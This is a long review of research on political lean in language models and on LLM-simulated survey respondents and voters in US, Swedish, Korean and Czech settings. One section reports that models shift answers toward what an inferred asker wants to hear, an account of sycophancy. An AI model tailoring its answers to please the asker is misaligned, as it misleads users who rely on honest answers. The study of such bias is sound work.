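Questions on which Democrats and Republicans disagree are a better test of whether a model leans left. If the model's errors are random in direction, it should be closer to Democrats on about half of these questions. If its training text or post-training made it lean left, that share should be well above half, and highest on the questions where the parties disagree most.

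Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, applied Santurkar's distance measure to six models in April 2026, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 57% to 63% of 1,540 Pew questions, and on 75% to 82% of the 293 questions with the widest partisan gaps.

Purely random errors would not produce this. But the models were closer to Republicans on about 40% of all the questions, so their errors could well vary by topic. A left lean on partisan questions and something like machine bias on the rest would fit the figures.

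Spreading answers evenly across the options is also unlikely to cause the lean, at least on economic questions. On the 59 economic questions that Grief-Albert and colleagues used, Democrats agree with one another more than Republicans do. An even spread therefore matches Republicans' answers more closely (a score of 0.83) than Democrats' (0.76), so a model with no opinions would appear to lean Republican.

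Törnberg and Schimmel then changed only who was asking. When the question began with "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question," the models were closer to Democrats on 14–43% of the 500 most partisan questions, down from 70–77%. An opening from a progressive Democrat raised the share from the original 70–77% to 85–93%. Measured by distance, the move to the right was about eight times as large as the move to the left.

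Their explanation is that the models were already answering as if a left-leaning person had asked. When the prompt didn't identify the asker, the models were asked which answer that person wanted to hear, and they chose the Democratic one 75% of the time. When asked to describe the person, they named a researcher, pollster or academic in 94% of replies. If this is right, part of the lean in published tests comes from what models have learned about people who give out questionnaires, and that part has little to do with heavy posters.

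This seems to be only part of the explanation. The models could have treated "As a conservative Republican" as an instruction to answer like one, although Törnberg and Schimmel argue that this cannot account for everything. More importantly, the lean remained when the asker was an ordinary American, a student or a retiree. Each of these moved the answers less than a tenth as far as the conservative Republican did.

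### Whether the lean persists in newer tests

Tests that don't use survey answer options also mostly find that models lean liberal. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), 7,434 people rated leading models' replies to 200 prompts taken from Reddit users. Liberals approved of the replies more than conservatives did for every model except xAI's Grok, though on a few issues most models' replies got more approval from conservatives. *PoliticsBench* (2026) put eight models through role-played conversations and scored them from −100 (conservative) to 100 (liberal). Seven scored between 19 and 39, and Grok averaged −8, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

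The most recent test, *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), used politicians' own posts. The models tested included GPT-5.6, and most of them favoured posts by Democrats and opposed posts by Republicans. The same models mostly opposed posts from Russia's ruling party and supported posts from its opposition. GPT-5.6 supported 42% of the Russian opposition's posts and 4% of the ruling side's. A left lean does not obviously explain the preference for the Russian opposition, which may reflect how most of the text available to the models describes the two sides.

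In Sweden, *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) found that the text six models wrote on political issues tended towards the positions of the Social Democrats, the country's largest party. Grok's text was tied between the Social Democrats and the Moderates, the prime minister's right-wing party. The Social Democrats are slightly left of centre on the economy but have moved right on crime and defence, so the result could come from a left lean or from a pull towards the largest party's views.

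Grok came out near the centre or to the right in several of these tests, which shows that learning from the web does not inevitably produce the lean. The difference could come from pre-training or post-training. xAI shares an owner with X, where Republicans wrote a modest majority of the political posts by 2024, and xAI also decides how to post-train Grok. Outsiders would need the tested model's base version and its training text to tell which stage made the difference.

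## Simulated respondents compared with real ones

Comparing simulated respondents with real ones is another way to test heavy posters' influence on a language model. If heavy posters shape how the model simulates other people, its simulated Democrats and Republicans should resemble the ones who post, and its simulations should be least accurate for the groups that write least.

### Totals, groups, individuals and relations

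Most comparisons of simulated and real respondents follow the same steps. Researchers start with a survey that real people have answered and write each respondent's traits, such as age, sex, race, education, income, ideology and party, into a short profile. They put the profile in a prompt with a survey question and its answer options, and record the model's reply. They repeat this for everyone in the sample, weight the simulated answers the same way as the real ones, and compare the two sets. Morris (2025), in *Your Polls On ChatGPT*, asked the model for the response that was "most likely given the question and persona".

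The comparison can concern the total, subgroups, individuals, or relations between variables, such as how strongly party predicts opinion. Success on one of these says little about the others. Suppose 60 of 100 Democrats and 40 of 100 Republicans support a proposal. A model that knows only each person's party, and always gives the likelier answer, produces this:

| | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
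| Support in the whole sample | 50% | 50% |
| Support among Democrats | 60% | 100% |
| Support among Republicans | 40% | 0% |
| Gap between the parties | 20 points | 100 points |
| Individuals whose answer the model matches | | 60% |

The total is exactly right because the errors in the two parties cancel, but the simulated parties disagree five times as much as the real ones. A model that drew its answers in the true proportions would get both parties right but match fewer individuals, only 52% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A high rate of individual matches is therefore no evidence that a simulation represents the groups accurately.

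### GPT-3 and three presidential elections

Lisa Argyle and colleagues at Brigham Young University made the method popular in 2023 with *Out of One, Many*. They gave GPT-3, a base model, profiles of people who had answered the American National Election Studies in 2012, 2016 and 2020. The model's choice of candidate correlated with the vote each person reported at 0.90 to 0.94. GPT-3's training text ended before the 2020 election, so it could not have included that result.

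Argyle and colleagues called this property algorithmic fidelity. They argued that a model has many patterns of opinion belonging to different groups, rather than one overall bias, and that a suitable profile brings out the matching pattern. If so, an excess of Democrats in the training text would do little harm.

The figures are tetrachoric correlations, which are designed for pairs of yes-or-no variables and look higher than ordinary correlations. In an evenly divided electorate, 0.90 to 0.94 means that the simulated and reported votes agree for about 86% to 89% of people. The profiles included party, and roughly nine in ten American partisans vote for their party's candidate, so a rule that used only party would also have done very well. Agreement was much weaker for people with no party leaning.

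### ChatGPT and feelings towards groups

In 2023, political scientists ran a harder test, using ratings instead of votes. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo, then the model behind ChatGPT, profiles of 7,530 people who had answered the same election surveys in 2016 or 2020. For each profile, the model rated 16 groups, including the parties, Muslims, immigrants and women, from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The researchers repeated this 30 times per person, producing 3.6 million ratings.

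The simulated averages for the whole sample looked plausible. They ranked the groups in nearly the right order, and each was within one standard deviation of the real average, though that is a loose standard for ratings that vary so much. Within both parties, the simulated ratings were too extreme, often by 10 to 20 points. For example, simulated Democrats liked liberals more and conservatives less than real Democrats did.

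The ratings also varied too little from person to person, which can mislead anyone who uses them to plan a survey. Suppose a researcher wants to detect a rise since 2012 in the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other. In the real answers, the gap rose by 7.8 points with a standard deviation of 31.4, so the researcher needs about 300 interviews for a 99% chance of detecting the rise. A researcher who relied on ChatGPT's answers, where the rise was 12.5 points with a standard deviation of 16.1, would plan only 33.

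The simulated data were least accurate on the relations between variables. The researchers ran 22 regressions that estimate how much each trait shifts a rating when the other traits stay the same. Of the coefficients from the simulated data, 48% differed significantly from the real ones, and 32% of those (about 15% of all coefficients) had the opposite sign. The simulated data were most accurate on the effect of ideology, overstated the effect of party, and were much less accurate on most other traits.

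Profiles with only political traits were about as accurate as full ones, while those with only demographic traits were far less accurate on the parties, liberals, conservatives, gay people and Muslims. The model evidently relied mostly on party and ideology.

The results also changed within three months. A rerun in June 2023 gave much the same ratings as the original run in April. In July, after OpenAI had updated the model, the same prompt produced milder ratings, and the coldest ratings rose the most. The researchers suspected that the cause was further training on human feedback or new training text, but only OpenAI could know.

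A model that learns from the people who write most of the political posts might portray partisans as extreme and hostile. A tendency to give the most typical answer could have the same effect. Many people rate the other party at or near zero, so a model that always gives the most common rating will rate that party lower than the average person does.

### Why simulated groups agree too much

Verasight's *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* gives an extreme example of simulated respondents varying less than real ones. When Verasight asked real adults in December 2025 how important an undergraduate degree is in today's job market, 43% said "somewhat important". Every simulated respondent gave that answer, whatever their age, income, party or race.

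On another question, about how often people had found it easy to get the healthcare they needed, the model's answers did vary, but mostly by income:

| Household income | Real people who said "always" or "usually" | Simulated people who did |
|---|---|---|
| Under $50,000 | 73% | 0% |
| $50,000 to $99,999 | 77% | 35% |
| $100,000 to $149,999 | 85% | 88% |
| Over $150,000 | 84% | 96% |

The gap between the poorest and richest households was 11 points among real respondents and 96 points among simulated ones. As in the invented example with two parties, the simulation extended a modest tendency in a group to almost all its members. Reporting bias may have contributed, because people write about appointments they could not get but rarely about those they could.

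Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, tested two ways of simulating survey answers with GPT-4o mini. They chose 84 policy questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, an academic survey of about 60,000 US adults, and divided the respondents into 20 groups by ideology, sex and race. In one version, the model answered each question 20 times as a member of each group. In the other, it estimated in a single reply what percentage of the group would choose each option.

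The direct estimates were closer to the real answers than the simulated individuals were in 77% of the 1,680 pairs of question and group, and their average distance from the real answers was roughly half as large. The simulated individuals agreed with one another far too much, and the model often chose the same option all 20 times. The direct estimates were slightly too spread out, but that error was a tenth as large.

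A model playing one person has to give a single answer, and it tends to choose the most likely one each time, so repeating the question cannot recover the minority view. A model asked for percentages can include the disagreement in its reply. The simulated individuals did better only where real people nearly all agreed, because the most common answer then covers almost everyone.

Gong and colleagues could also roughly predict the error of a direct estimate from the group and the wording of the question, which together explained about half the variation in error on held-out questions. Nothing they tried predicted the errors of simulated individuals. But the direct method doesn't simulate individuals, so it cannot show whether the people who want stricter gun laws also want higher taxes. Another drawback is that GPT-4o mini's training text ran to October 2023, seven months after the survey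 was published, so the text may have included some of the results.

A model's simulated answers for separate groups should at least be consistent with its answer for the whole population. *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?* (Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, 2026) tested this without a large survey. It had models rate how harmful various claims would be to particular groups of people, answering as a man, as a woman and as an average person. If the population consists of men and women, its average rating must lie between theirs.

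Neumann and colleagues tested four divisive topics and found that the average did so for at least 80% of claims in only 12 of 96 combinations of model, topic and prompt. The gap between simulated men and women also varied widely between models. On claims about abortion, one version of GPT-3.5 put them 3.4 points apart on a six-point scale, while GPT-4 put them 0.07 apart. When a model's answer for the "average person" is not an average of its answers for groups, a researcher who infers an implicit belief from the group answers will describe a different electorate from one who asks the model directly.

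### Thirty policy questions and about thirty models

Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, tested many more models with the person-by-person method. The abstract of their draft gives the number as 18, but the results list about 30, from tiny models that run on a laptop to commercial ones such as GPT-5 mini and Claude 3 Haiku. Each model answered 30 questions from the 2021 Cooperative Election Study, on abortion, guns, immigration, healthcare, the environment and trade, as each of more than 17,000 respondents.

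The best model matched 72% of individual answers. A model that always gave the majority's answer would have matched about 57%, so the profiles removed roughly a third of the errors. When models estimated the share of the whole public that supports a policy, their average error ranged from 8 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 24 for the weakest model. Gemini was off by 30 points on its worst question. Larger models did better, but newer models were not clearly better than older ones.

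Errors were much larger for party groups than for the whole sample. GPT-3.5 missed by 10 points on average for the whole sample, 17 for independents, 18 for Democrats and 30 for Republicans. The typical error was largest for Republicans in every model except GPT-5 mini, which did slightly worse on independents.

Shor and colleagues also placed each person on a single left–right line based on their 30 answers. For nearly every model, the simulated parties were further apart than the real ones, usually more than twice as far. They conclude that the models rely on partisan stereotypes and make little use of other traits.

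Reordering the traits in the profile, without changing the wording, also changed the results. Shor and colleagues tried 100 random orders with GPT-3.5 and 200 respondents. Support for limiting abortion to cases of rape, incest or danger to the mother's life ranged from 21% to 41%, and support for more border patrols from 32% to 38%. Some of this spread could be random variation, since 200 respondents is a small sample and a model can answer the same prompt differently each time.

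### Verasight's four studies

Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in simulated surveys failing, but its reports are detailed enough to show which questions simulated respondents can answer accurately.

In the first, Morris tested six OpenAI models on the profiles of 1,500 people whom Verasight had surveyed in June 2025. The best model, GPT-4o mini, missed Trump's approval by 4 points, and the worst missed by 23. GPT-4o mini predicted approval for about one in five of the people who actually disapproved of Trump, and it made the opposite mistake about as often, so many of these errors cancelled in the total. Verasight later raised its estimate of the average error across demographic subgroups from 8 points to more than 10.

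The model was badly wrong about a proposal to limit local zoning rules so that developers could build more homes. Among real people, 28% were in favour, 43% were against and 29% did not know. Among simulated people, 59% were in favour, 41% were against and none were undecided. A client relying on the simulation would have concluded that an unpopular policy had majority support.

For the second study, Morris, Leff and Enns (2025), in *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research*, switched to GPT-5, told it to reason step by step, and gave it each person's voting record and view of Trump's tariffs. The best version came within a point of the real figure for voting intention in the 2026 congressional elections, but it did worst on Trump approval, so tuning the method on an election would have made it worse for measuring approval. On whether to deport most undocumented immigrants or offer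 them legal status, the error was 11.3 points.

The third study covered 52 questions, many of them on health, education, technology and daily life. GPT-5.2's estimates were off by an average of 14.5 points per answer option, so the earlier political questions had been easier.

In June 2026 Verasight published its attempt to build the most accurate simulated respondents it could. It drew 1,000 profiles from census records and used interviews with about 15,000 real people to assign each profile a likely party, ideology, past vote, view of their finances and news source. GPT-5.4 then gave a probability for each answer to 16 political questions, instead of choosing one answer. The average error was 6.6 points. The errors on congressional vote (1.8 points) and Trump approval (2.1) were close to what a repeat survey of the same size would produce. The error was 12.8 points on how much people had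 heard about the US strike on Venezuela.

Some of the simulated sample's accuracy on the vote came from real interviews, because Verasight weighted the sample to match the political attitudes of the same 15,000 people whose answers it used as the benchmark. Combining GPT with Claude left the overall error almost unchanged, and Verasight infers that models from different developers share the same biases. Training on the same web text could explain this, but so could similar post-training.

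The average error was 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents. Simulated Democrats were not far enough to the left and simulated Republicans not far enough to the right, the reverse of what Shor and colleagues found, so models do not always make partisans too extreme. One difference is that GPT-5.4 gave probabilities, which allow for disagreement within a party. Verasight also predicted each profile's party and past vote with separate models, so it may have assigned past Trump votes to some simulated Democrats, though few real Democrats voted for him.

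### Which groups the models get wrong

Qu and Wang (2024), in *Performance and biases of Large Language Models in public opinion simulation*, looked at groups within the United States and at six countries. They had GPT-3.5 answer as respondents to the World Values Survey of 2010 to 2014 and say whether protecting the environment or economic growth should come first. Their results for American groups do not fit neatly with those of the later tests:

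| Test | Worst match | Best match |
|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues, by ideology | Very conservative people | Moderates |
| Shor and colleagues, by party, in most models | Republicans | Democrats |
| Verasight, June 2026, by party | Democrats | Independents |
| Qu and Wang, by age, class and education | Younger, poorer and less educated people | Older, better-off and university-educated people |

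How well simulated respondents match independents depends on the measure. Independents are hard to match individually, as Argyle and colleagues found, because the label is a weak predictor of how a person votes. As a group they are often divided fairly evenly, so a method that pulls every group towards 50% will get their percentages nearly right by accident.

The evidence on race is also mixed. In Morris's test, 85% of simulated Black respondents disapproved of Trump, compared with 70% of real ones. Gong and colleagues found almost no difference in accuracy by race, but they compared only white people with everyone else, which could hide errors for individual minority groups.

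Shor and colleagues say that models fail on rare combinations such as Black Republicans, but their figures for GPT-3.5 don't support this. The average error was 27 points for the 121 Black Republicans in the sample and 29 for the 4,156 white Republicans. Among Democrats, the error was somewhat larger for Black respondents than for white ones, at 21 points against 17, but being a Republican affected the error more than belonging to a small group did.

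Gaps between countries were larger. Qu and Wang measured agreement between simulated and real individuals with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The United States scored 0.24, Japan 0.02 and South Africa 0.01. The prompts for Japan, Brazil and Sweden were in the local language. Across the six countries, having English as a main language made little difference. The Western countries scored higher, but there were only two of them, the United States and Sweden.

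The most recent test outside the English-speaking world, Kim and Cho's *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026), compared about 8,000 simulated Koreans per model with a national survey of 8,693 people. The eight yes-or-no questions were about people's use of digital services such as messaging, video streaming and generative AI, not about politics. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash missed the 2024 figures by 17 points on average, and EXAONE, a Korean model from LG, by 14.

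The models' estimates for groups by age and sex were less accurate than assuming that every group matched the national average. That assumption would have produced an error of 11.6 points, while the models' errors were 18 and 15 points. Gemini exaggerated the gap in digital use between young and old, and its estimate of streaming among people in their sixties was 64 points too low. EXAONE had no such steep age pattern, but the size of its errors varied by service.

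To separate the effect of question order from the model's randomness, Kim and Cho also ran the original order three times. No figure changed by more than 2.8 points between these runs. When they shuffled the questions, the share of simulated people who watched short videos rose from 33% to 60%. In another experiment, they reworded only the short-video question, removing a term that Koreans associate with subscription streaming and naming YouTube Shorts, Instagram Reels and TikTok instead. Gemini's figure rose from 32% to 77%.

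### Too little text or too little to go on

Qu and Wang attribute the gaps they found to training data in which some groups and countries are more visible than others. None of the tests, including theirs, measured how much each group writes. The gaps could also arise because the traits in a profile predict some people's opinions poorly. For example, no one can tell what a 40-year-old independent thinks of tariffs from a list of traits, however much independents write.

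A model that predicts individuals' answers poorly can still get a group's percentages right, just as a pollster can report that 52% of independents favour something without being able to guess which ones. But the percentages will be wrong if the model always gives the most likely answer for each person. When people's traits don't predict their answers, the group is usually divided, and the simulation will make it appear to agree. Asking the model for percentages should remove this error, but not errors caused by the model's lack of information about the group.

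When Gong and colleagues did so, race and sex made almost no difference to accuracy, but very conservative people were still harder to estimate. The error in their estimated average answer was larger than the error for moderates by 6.5 percentage points of the response scale. Neither explanation fits this well, because ideology is among the best predictors of opinion on policy, and very conservative people are common among those who post most about politics. The error may come from the content of the text rather than its amount, for instance if opponents of conservatives wrote much of the text about them. A left lean from post-training would have the same effect.

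Accuracy by age does not follow the amount of writing either. In Qu and Wang's test, the simulation matched older Americans better than younger ones. In Korea, Gemini's average error was 11.5 points for people aged 70 and over and 20.5 for people in their forties. If a lack of text were the main problem, people over 65 should be the hardest to simulate, because they are the least likely to use social media.

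A lack of text is a more plausible explanation for the gaps between countries, but weak predictors could also explain them in Qu and Wang's study. On the environmental question, they gave the model up to five extra facts about a person, such as donations to environmental groups. When the model had to choose between the two priorities, its agreement with real Americans was no better than chance without these facts and 0.27 with them. Such facts may predict someone's priorities well in the United States, where the environment divides the parties, but much less well in Japan or South Africa.

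A simple statistical model beat the language models in Boelaert and colleagues' test of machine bias, so the traits contained information that the language models did not use. Kim and Cho found something similar. For the six services that the survey had also covered in 2023, repeating that year's figure for each age and sex group would have missed the 2024 figure by 3.7 points, while Gemini and EXAONE missed by more than 13. Koreans' habits were easy to predict from age and sex, but the models' predictions of what people of each age do were wrong.

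## Tests against election results

Surveys have errors, so a gap between simulated and real respondents may come partly from the survey. Official election counts are a cleaner benchmark, but news sites, encyclopaedias and forums all publish them, so a model trained after the vote has probably learned the result.

### Why replaying a past election proves little

*Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* compared language models' predictions with the result of the 2021 Czech parliamentary elections. For each of 3,880 people from a national survey, the researchers wrote a Czech prompt containing ten facts about the person, such as age, education, district, income and interest in politics. The prompt ended with "In the 2021 parliamentary elections, I voted for:". Four OpenAI models gave the probability that the person had voted and the probability that they had chosen each party.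 The researchers weighted each person's party probabilities by the chance that they had voted, then added them up. The best models missed the official result by about 2.5 percentage points per party, roughly as close as late pre-election polls.

The models' training text ran to October 2023 or June 2024, at least two years after the vote. When the researchers asked GPT-4.1 directly for the result, it was off by only 0.5 points. The profiles contained no election statistics, but the model had evidently learned them in training. The simulation may have used that knowledge, so nobody can tell how large its error would have been without it. Verasight makes the same objection to most earlier tests of simulated voters, including some of its own.

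An out-of-sample test avoids this problem if the researchers also choose their method before the vote. If they try several models and prompts after an election and then feature the one that matched the result, they have used the result to choose their method. Gayo-Avello made the same criticism of forecasts based on tweets.

A model's failure to reproduce a past election result is more informative than its success. If its training text almost certainly contained the result, the error is unlikely to come from a lack of information.

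### Inferring a forecast from exit polls

In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) wrote 573 questions about the presidential race and put each in 22 versions, for a total of more than 12,000 prompts. They began before the vote and sent the prompts to 12 models almost every day from 23 July to 12 November 2024. Eight of the models had no web access, one was a search model from Perplexity, and three were ordinary models that the researchers had connected to Google Search.

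Many of the models refused to predict the winner, presumably because their developers had trained them to avoid election forecasts. Cen and colleagues therefore worked out an implicit belief from other answers. They asked each model to predict how people would answer exit-poll questions, for voters as a whole and separately for those who voted for Kamala Harris, Donald Trump or Joe Biden. (They had planned the study before Biden left the race and kept the questions about him.)

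Suppose a model predicts that 30% of Harris voters, 70% of Trump voters and 48% of all voters will choose a certain answer. If everyone votes for one of the two, the figure for all voters must be the average of the two groups, weighted by their size. With t as Trump's share of the vote:

0.30 × (1 − t) + 0.70 × t = 0.48

t = (0.48 − 0.30) ÷ (0.70 − 0.30) = 0.45

The answers imply 45% for Trump and 55% for Harris, although the model never gave a forecast. Cen and colleagues applied this reasoning to all of a question's answer options and all days before the election at once, and looked for a single set of vote shares that fitted.

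GPT-4o's implied winner changed with the question. Questions about issues, such as education, immigration and climate change, tended to imply a Harris win. Questions about the candidates, the federal government's performance and the prospects of the next generation tended to imply a Trump win. For some questions, no set of vote shares fits GPT-4o's predictions. For example, the share of voters it predicted would expect a better life for the next generation was lower overall than among Harris, Trump or Biden voters, which is impossible if the overall share is an average of the shares in those groups.

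Some of this inconsistency arises because the formula divides by the gap between the two candidates' voters, so a narrow gap magnifies small errors. In the example above, raising the figure for all voters from 48% to 50% lifts Trump's implied share from 45% to 50%. If the two groups were at 44% and 52% instead, the same change would lift it from 50% to 75%.

The inference also combines the model's picture of the whole electorate with its picture of each side. Simulated partisans are often more extreme than real ones. If the model in the example put Trump voters at 80% instead of 70%, with the other figures unchanged, Trump's implied share would fall to 36%. An exaggerated picture of Trump's supporters could make the public look closer to Harris's supporters, which may be why the issue questions favoured Harris. Cen and colleagues did not test this. They also left the comparison with the real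 exit polls to later work, so their study shows that the implied forecasts conflict but not how far each was from the truth.

### Overestimating Harris's popularity

*Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?*, by Riya Parikh and two members of the same team, compares part of this dataset with real polls. It checks the models' predictions of how many voters would have a favourable opinion of each candidate against five national polls, drawn at random from an archive, with interviews between late July and late October 2024.

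All nine model set-ups that gave usable figures overestimated Harris's favourability. The median prediction was about 60%, some 10 to 15 points above the polls, which showed opinion of her split almost evenly. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o predicted well over 80%. The errors for Trump were mostly 5 to 10 points, with predictions too low compared with Quinnipiac and Gallup and too high compared with Ipsos, ABC and CNN.

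A lean towards Democrats alone would not explain the models' errors, because it should have made them underestimate Trump by about as much as they overestimated Harris. The researchers suggest that the models had less text to extrapolate from for Harris, who became the candidate only that summer, than for Trump, who had been in the news for a decade. This fits the expectation that skewed text distorts a model's picture most where it has few published polls to draw on. The models' own preferences seem a less likely cause. When Cen and colleagues asked which candidate was the most likeable, the models on average rated Harris and Trump about equally, though a large share of replies named neither.

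Web access did not reliably improve accuracy, which is evidence against outdated information being the only cause of the models' errors. The two most accurate models were the web-connected version of Gemini and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had no web access. However, this part of the test was weak because Cen and colleagues had limited the length of replies to save money, and the limit cut off many replies from web-connected models before they reached an answer.

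The comparison also leaves out three models that refused to give figures for Harris or gave none that the researchers could use, and those that answered may have been the more overconfident ones. The prompts asked about voters, while three of the five polls interviewed all adults. Every model was too high on average over the season, but single replies could differ widely. In one published reply that goes against the pattern, Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicted on 23 September that 42% would see Harris favourably and 51% unfavourably.

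### Simulated electorates in 2024

In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) simulated voters one by one and examined how the description of each voter affects the result. They sampled 1,000 people per state from census data, giving each only an age, sex, race and state. A language model then expanded these profiles to different levels of detail. One version added facts such as income and occupation, a fuller one also added political views and habits, and the fullest was a free-form biography.

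When Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the profiles and simulated the votes, profiles with only census data came closest to the actual 2024 result. The simulated vote became more Democratic as the model wrote more about each person, and with full biographies, Harris won every state.

The same model cast the votes each time, so the additional Democratic votes must have come from the details it had invented. When asked to fill in the life of a typical resident, it described someone further left than the state's real residents.

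The simulations of 2016 and 2020 drifted left in the same way, although the training text presumably contained both results. Li and colleagues found the same drift when they paired six open models as profile writers and voters, and instructions to stay neutral made little difference. Simulated voters whose profiles had more model-written detail were also more likely to prefer an expensive, environmentally friendly car to a cheaper one.

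This test gives the strongest evidence of all the election tests that models portray the public as further left than it is. It does not show where the lean comes from, because Li and colleagues did not compare base models with their post-trained versions. Post-training may favour a kind of character that happens to vote Democratic. Reporting bias could also contribute, since the people others write about at length are not a random sample of a state's residents.

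In *General Decision Models*, Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger simulation, with about 330,000 voters built from real social-media users. Each prompt gave a person's state, five demographic traits and recent posts. The model was a version of the open Chinese model Qwen, retrained to give a probability for each of a fixed set of options instead of writing text. Duan and colleagues asked for each vote twice, once with the candidates in each order, and averaged the probabilities by state.

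The simulation picked the right winner in 47 of 51 contests (the 50 states and Washington, DC). Copying the 2020 map would have got 45 right, because only six states changed sides between 2020 and 2024. The model also dates from 2026, so it may have learned the result. An earlier version of the simulation used GPT-4o mini, whose training text ended in October 2023. It got 46 right, and its errors in the vote shares were about half as large.

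A simulation can predict winners well and vote shares badly because the winner depends only on which side of 50% the average falls. Models of this type also tend to be overconfident. In a separate test with known probabilities, a commercial model called Jev gave the most likely option a probability of 89% on average, when its true probability was 36%.

The simulation got four states wrong, each time giving Harris a state that Trump won. Every version overestimated Harris's share, by two to six points on average. This lean can appear without the posts. Duan and colleagues also ran Jev on another pool of voters with only demographic facts, and every state it got wrong was again a Trump state that it gave to Harris. In that run, liberal Republicans switched to Harris about twice as often as conservative Democrats switched to Trump. The posts may still add to the lean, since people who post about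 politics differ from those who do not, but how much they add is unknown because the model and the pool of voters changed at the same time.

### A simulation that favoured Trump

In *FLOCK VOTE*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) came much closer to the real result. They simulated 1,000 voters in each of the seven swing states with a version of Qwen-Max from April 2024, so its training data could not have included the outcome. Each profile had eight traits, including education and religion but not party. The prompt also summarised the candidates' positions on the economy, immigration and abortion. In the simulation, Trump won six of the seven states and Harris won Nevada by 0.17 points, whereas Trump actually won all seven.

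Since all seven states went the same way, this is closer to one correct prediction than to six. Zhou and colleagues also ran other models on Georgia, which Trump won by 2.2 points, with and without the candidates' positions:

| Model | Lead without the positions | Lead with the positions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Max, April 2024 | Harris by 2.7 | Trump by 10.0 |
| Qwen-Max, September 2024 | Harris by 15.0 | Harris by 16.1 |
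| GPT-4o | Trump by 3.8 | Harris by 7.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Harris by 6.2 | Harris by 1.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Harris by 14.5 | Harris by 4.7 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | Trump by 7.5 | Trump by 1.6 |

When the prompt included the positions, four of the six models put Harris ahead, including a version of Qwen-Max only five months newer than the one Zhou and colleagues featured. The featured version also put Harris ahead until the researchers added the positions. Its Trump lead in Georgia therefore came more from the text in the prompt than from what the model had learned about Georgians, and the lead was nearly eight points too large.

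Zhou and colleagues say they chose a Chinese model to avoid the political bias of American ones, but also call the choice "fortuitous". In their favour, every model they tested in Pennsylvania picked Trump. But the prompt's wording mattered there too. Across eight versions of the background text, all meant to be neutral, Harris's support in Pennsylvania ranged from 36.2% to 58.6%. For one simulated elderly woman, changing the order in which the reply listed the candidates turned a 50% chance of voting for Harris into a 50% chance of voting for Trump.

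This range is wide enough to include a win for either candidate in any close state. A right or wrong prediction from one model and one prompt is therefore weak evidence. The tendency of many models, tested by many research teams, to favour Harris is harder to attribute to chance.

### The 2026 midterms

Verasight ran a stricter test on 14 Senate races in 2026 and finalized its estimates five weeks before the vote. Its researchers drew 1,000 profiles per state from a table of 21 million combinations of traits. They had adjusted the table to match the 2024 election results and Pew's 2026 figures for how many Americans identify with each party. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol then estimated the probability that each profiled person would vote for each candidate.

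The table below compares the simulation with polling averages from the same date. The typical error is the root-mean-square error of the margin between the two parties, so large misses count more. The third row is the part of the error that varies from race to race, calculated by subtracting the square of the average lean from the square of the typical error and taking the square root.

| | Simulated voters | Polling averages |
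|---|---|---|
| Typical error | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean | 5.7 points too Republican | 3.8 points too Republican |
| Typical error without the lean | 6.0 points | 5.1 points |
| Correct winners | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

About two thirds of the simulation's extra squared error relative to the polls came from its larger lean towards Republicans. Without the lean, it was only slightly worse than the polls at predicting the differences between races. With 14 races, a gap of this size could be partly luck.

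The simulated voters also got the direction of most differences between groups right, but the differences were too small. Verasight's estimates for the groups had a correlation of 0.79 with those from a CNN survey of voters. The errors were largest for young people, independents who leaned to neither party, and people who had not voted in 2024.

Verasight scored the estimates against the count as of 5 November, so votes counted later may have changed the figures a little. Democrats ultimately gained nine Senate seats for a 56–44 majority, according to *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath* (Stevenson, 2026). Stevenson also compared five organisations' final polls with the results in the six races that the Cook Political Report, an election-rating newsletter, had called toss-ups. Democrats won all six. The average error ranged from 2.1 points for The New York Times and Siena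 to 7.15 for Emerson, and every miss of more than 5 points understated the Democrats. The simulation erred in the same direction as many real polls, but by more.

*Polling Without People* (Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues, 2026) erred in the opposite direction. The researchers, mainly at the University of Amsterdam, simulated one week of polling for the 2026 House elections. They gave each simulated voter a biography, memories of important events and, in some cases, news to read. The model then predicted, in several steps, whether each person would vote and for whom. They used post-stratification to turn the answers into national and district estimates.

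The simulation had Democrats ahead by 18.7 points, compared with 8.7 in the polling average. Simulated voters who based their decision on news favoured the Democrats more than those who saw none, though this difference was quite uncertain. Jonaitis and colleagues describe "leftward bias" as a persistent problem.

The benchmark is a polling average rather than the actual vote. If the House polls understated Democrats by as much as the Senate averages did in Verasight's test, the true Democratic margin was about 12.5 points, and the simulation still overstated it by about 6 points.

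### Why the two simulations erred in opposite directions

The two simulations may differ mainly in how closely each tied its voters to the last election. Verasight adjusted its profiles to match 2024, when Trump won. If a profile shows that someone voted for Trump, a model will usually predict another Republican vote, and may underestimate how often voters switch.

Suppose 54% of a state's voters chose Trump and 46% chose Harris. In the next election, the same people vote, but 10% of the Trump voters and 3% of the Harris voters switch sides. The Democrat gets 0.97 × 46 + 0.10 × 54, or 50%, a tie. A simulation that assumes 5% of each side will switch would give the Democrat 46.4% and show the Republican ahead by 7 points.

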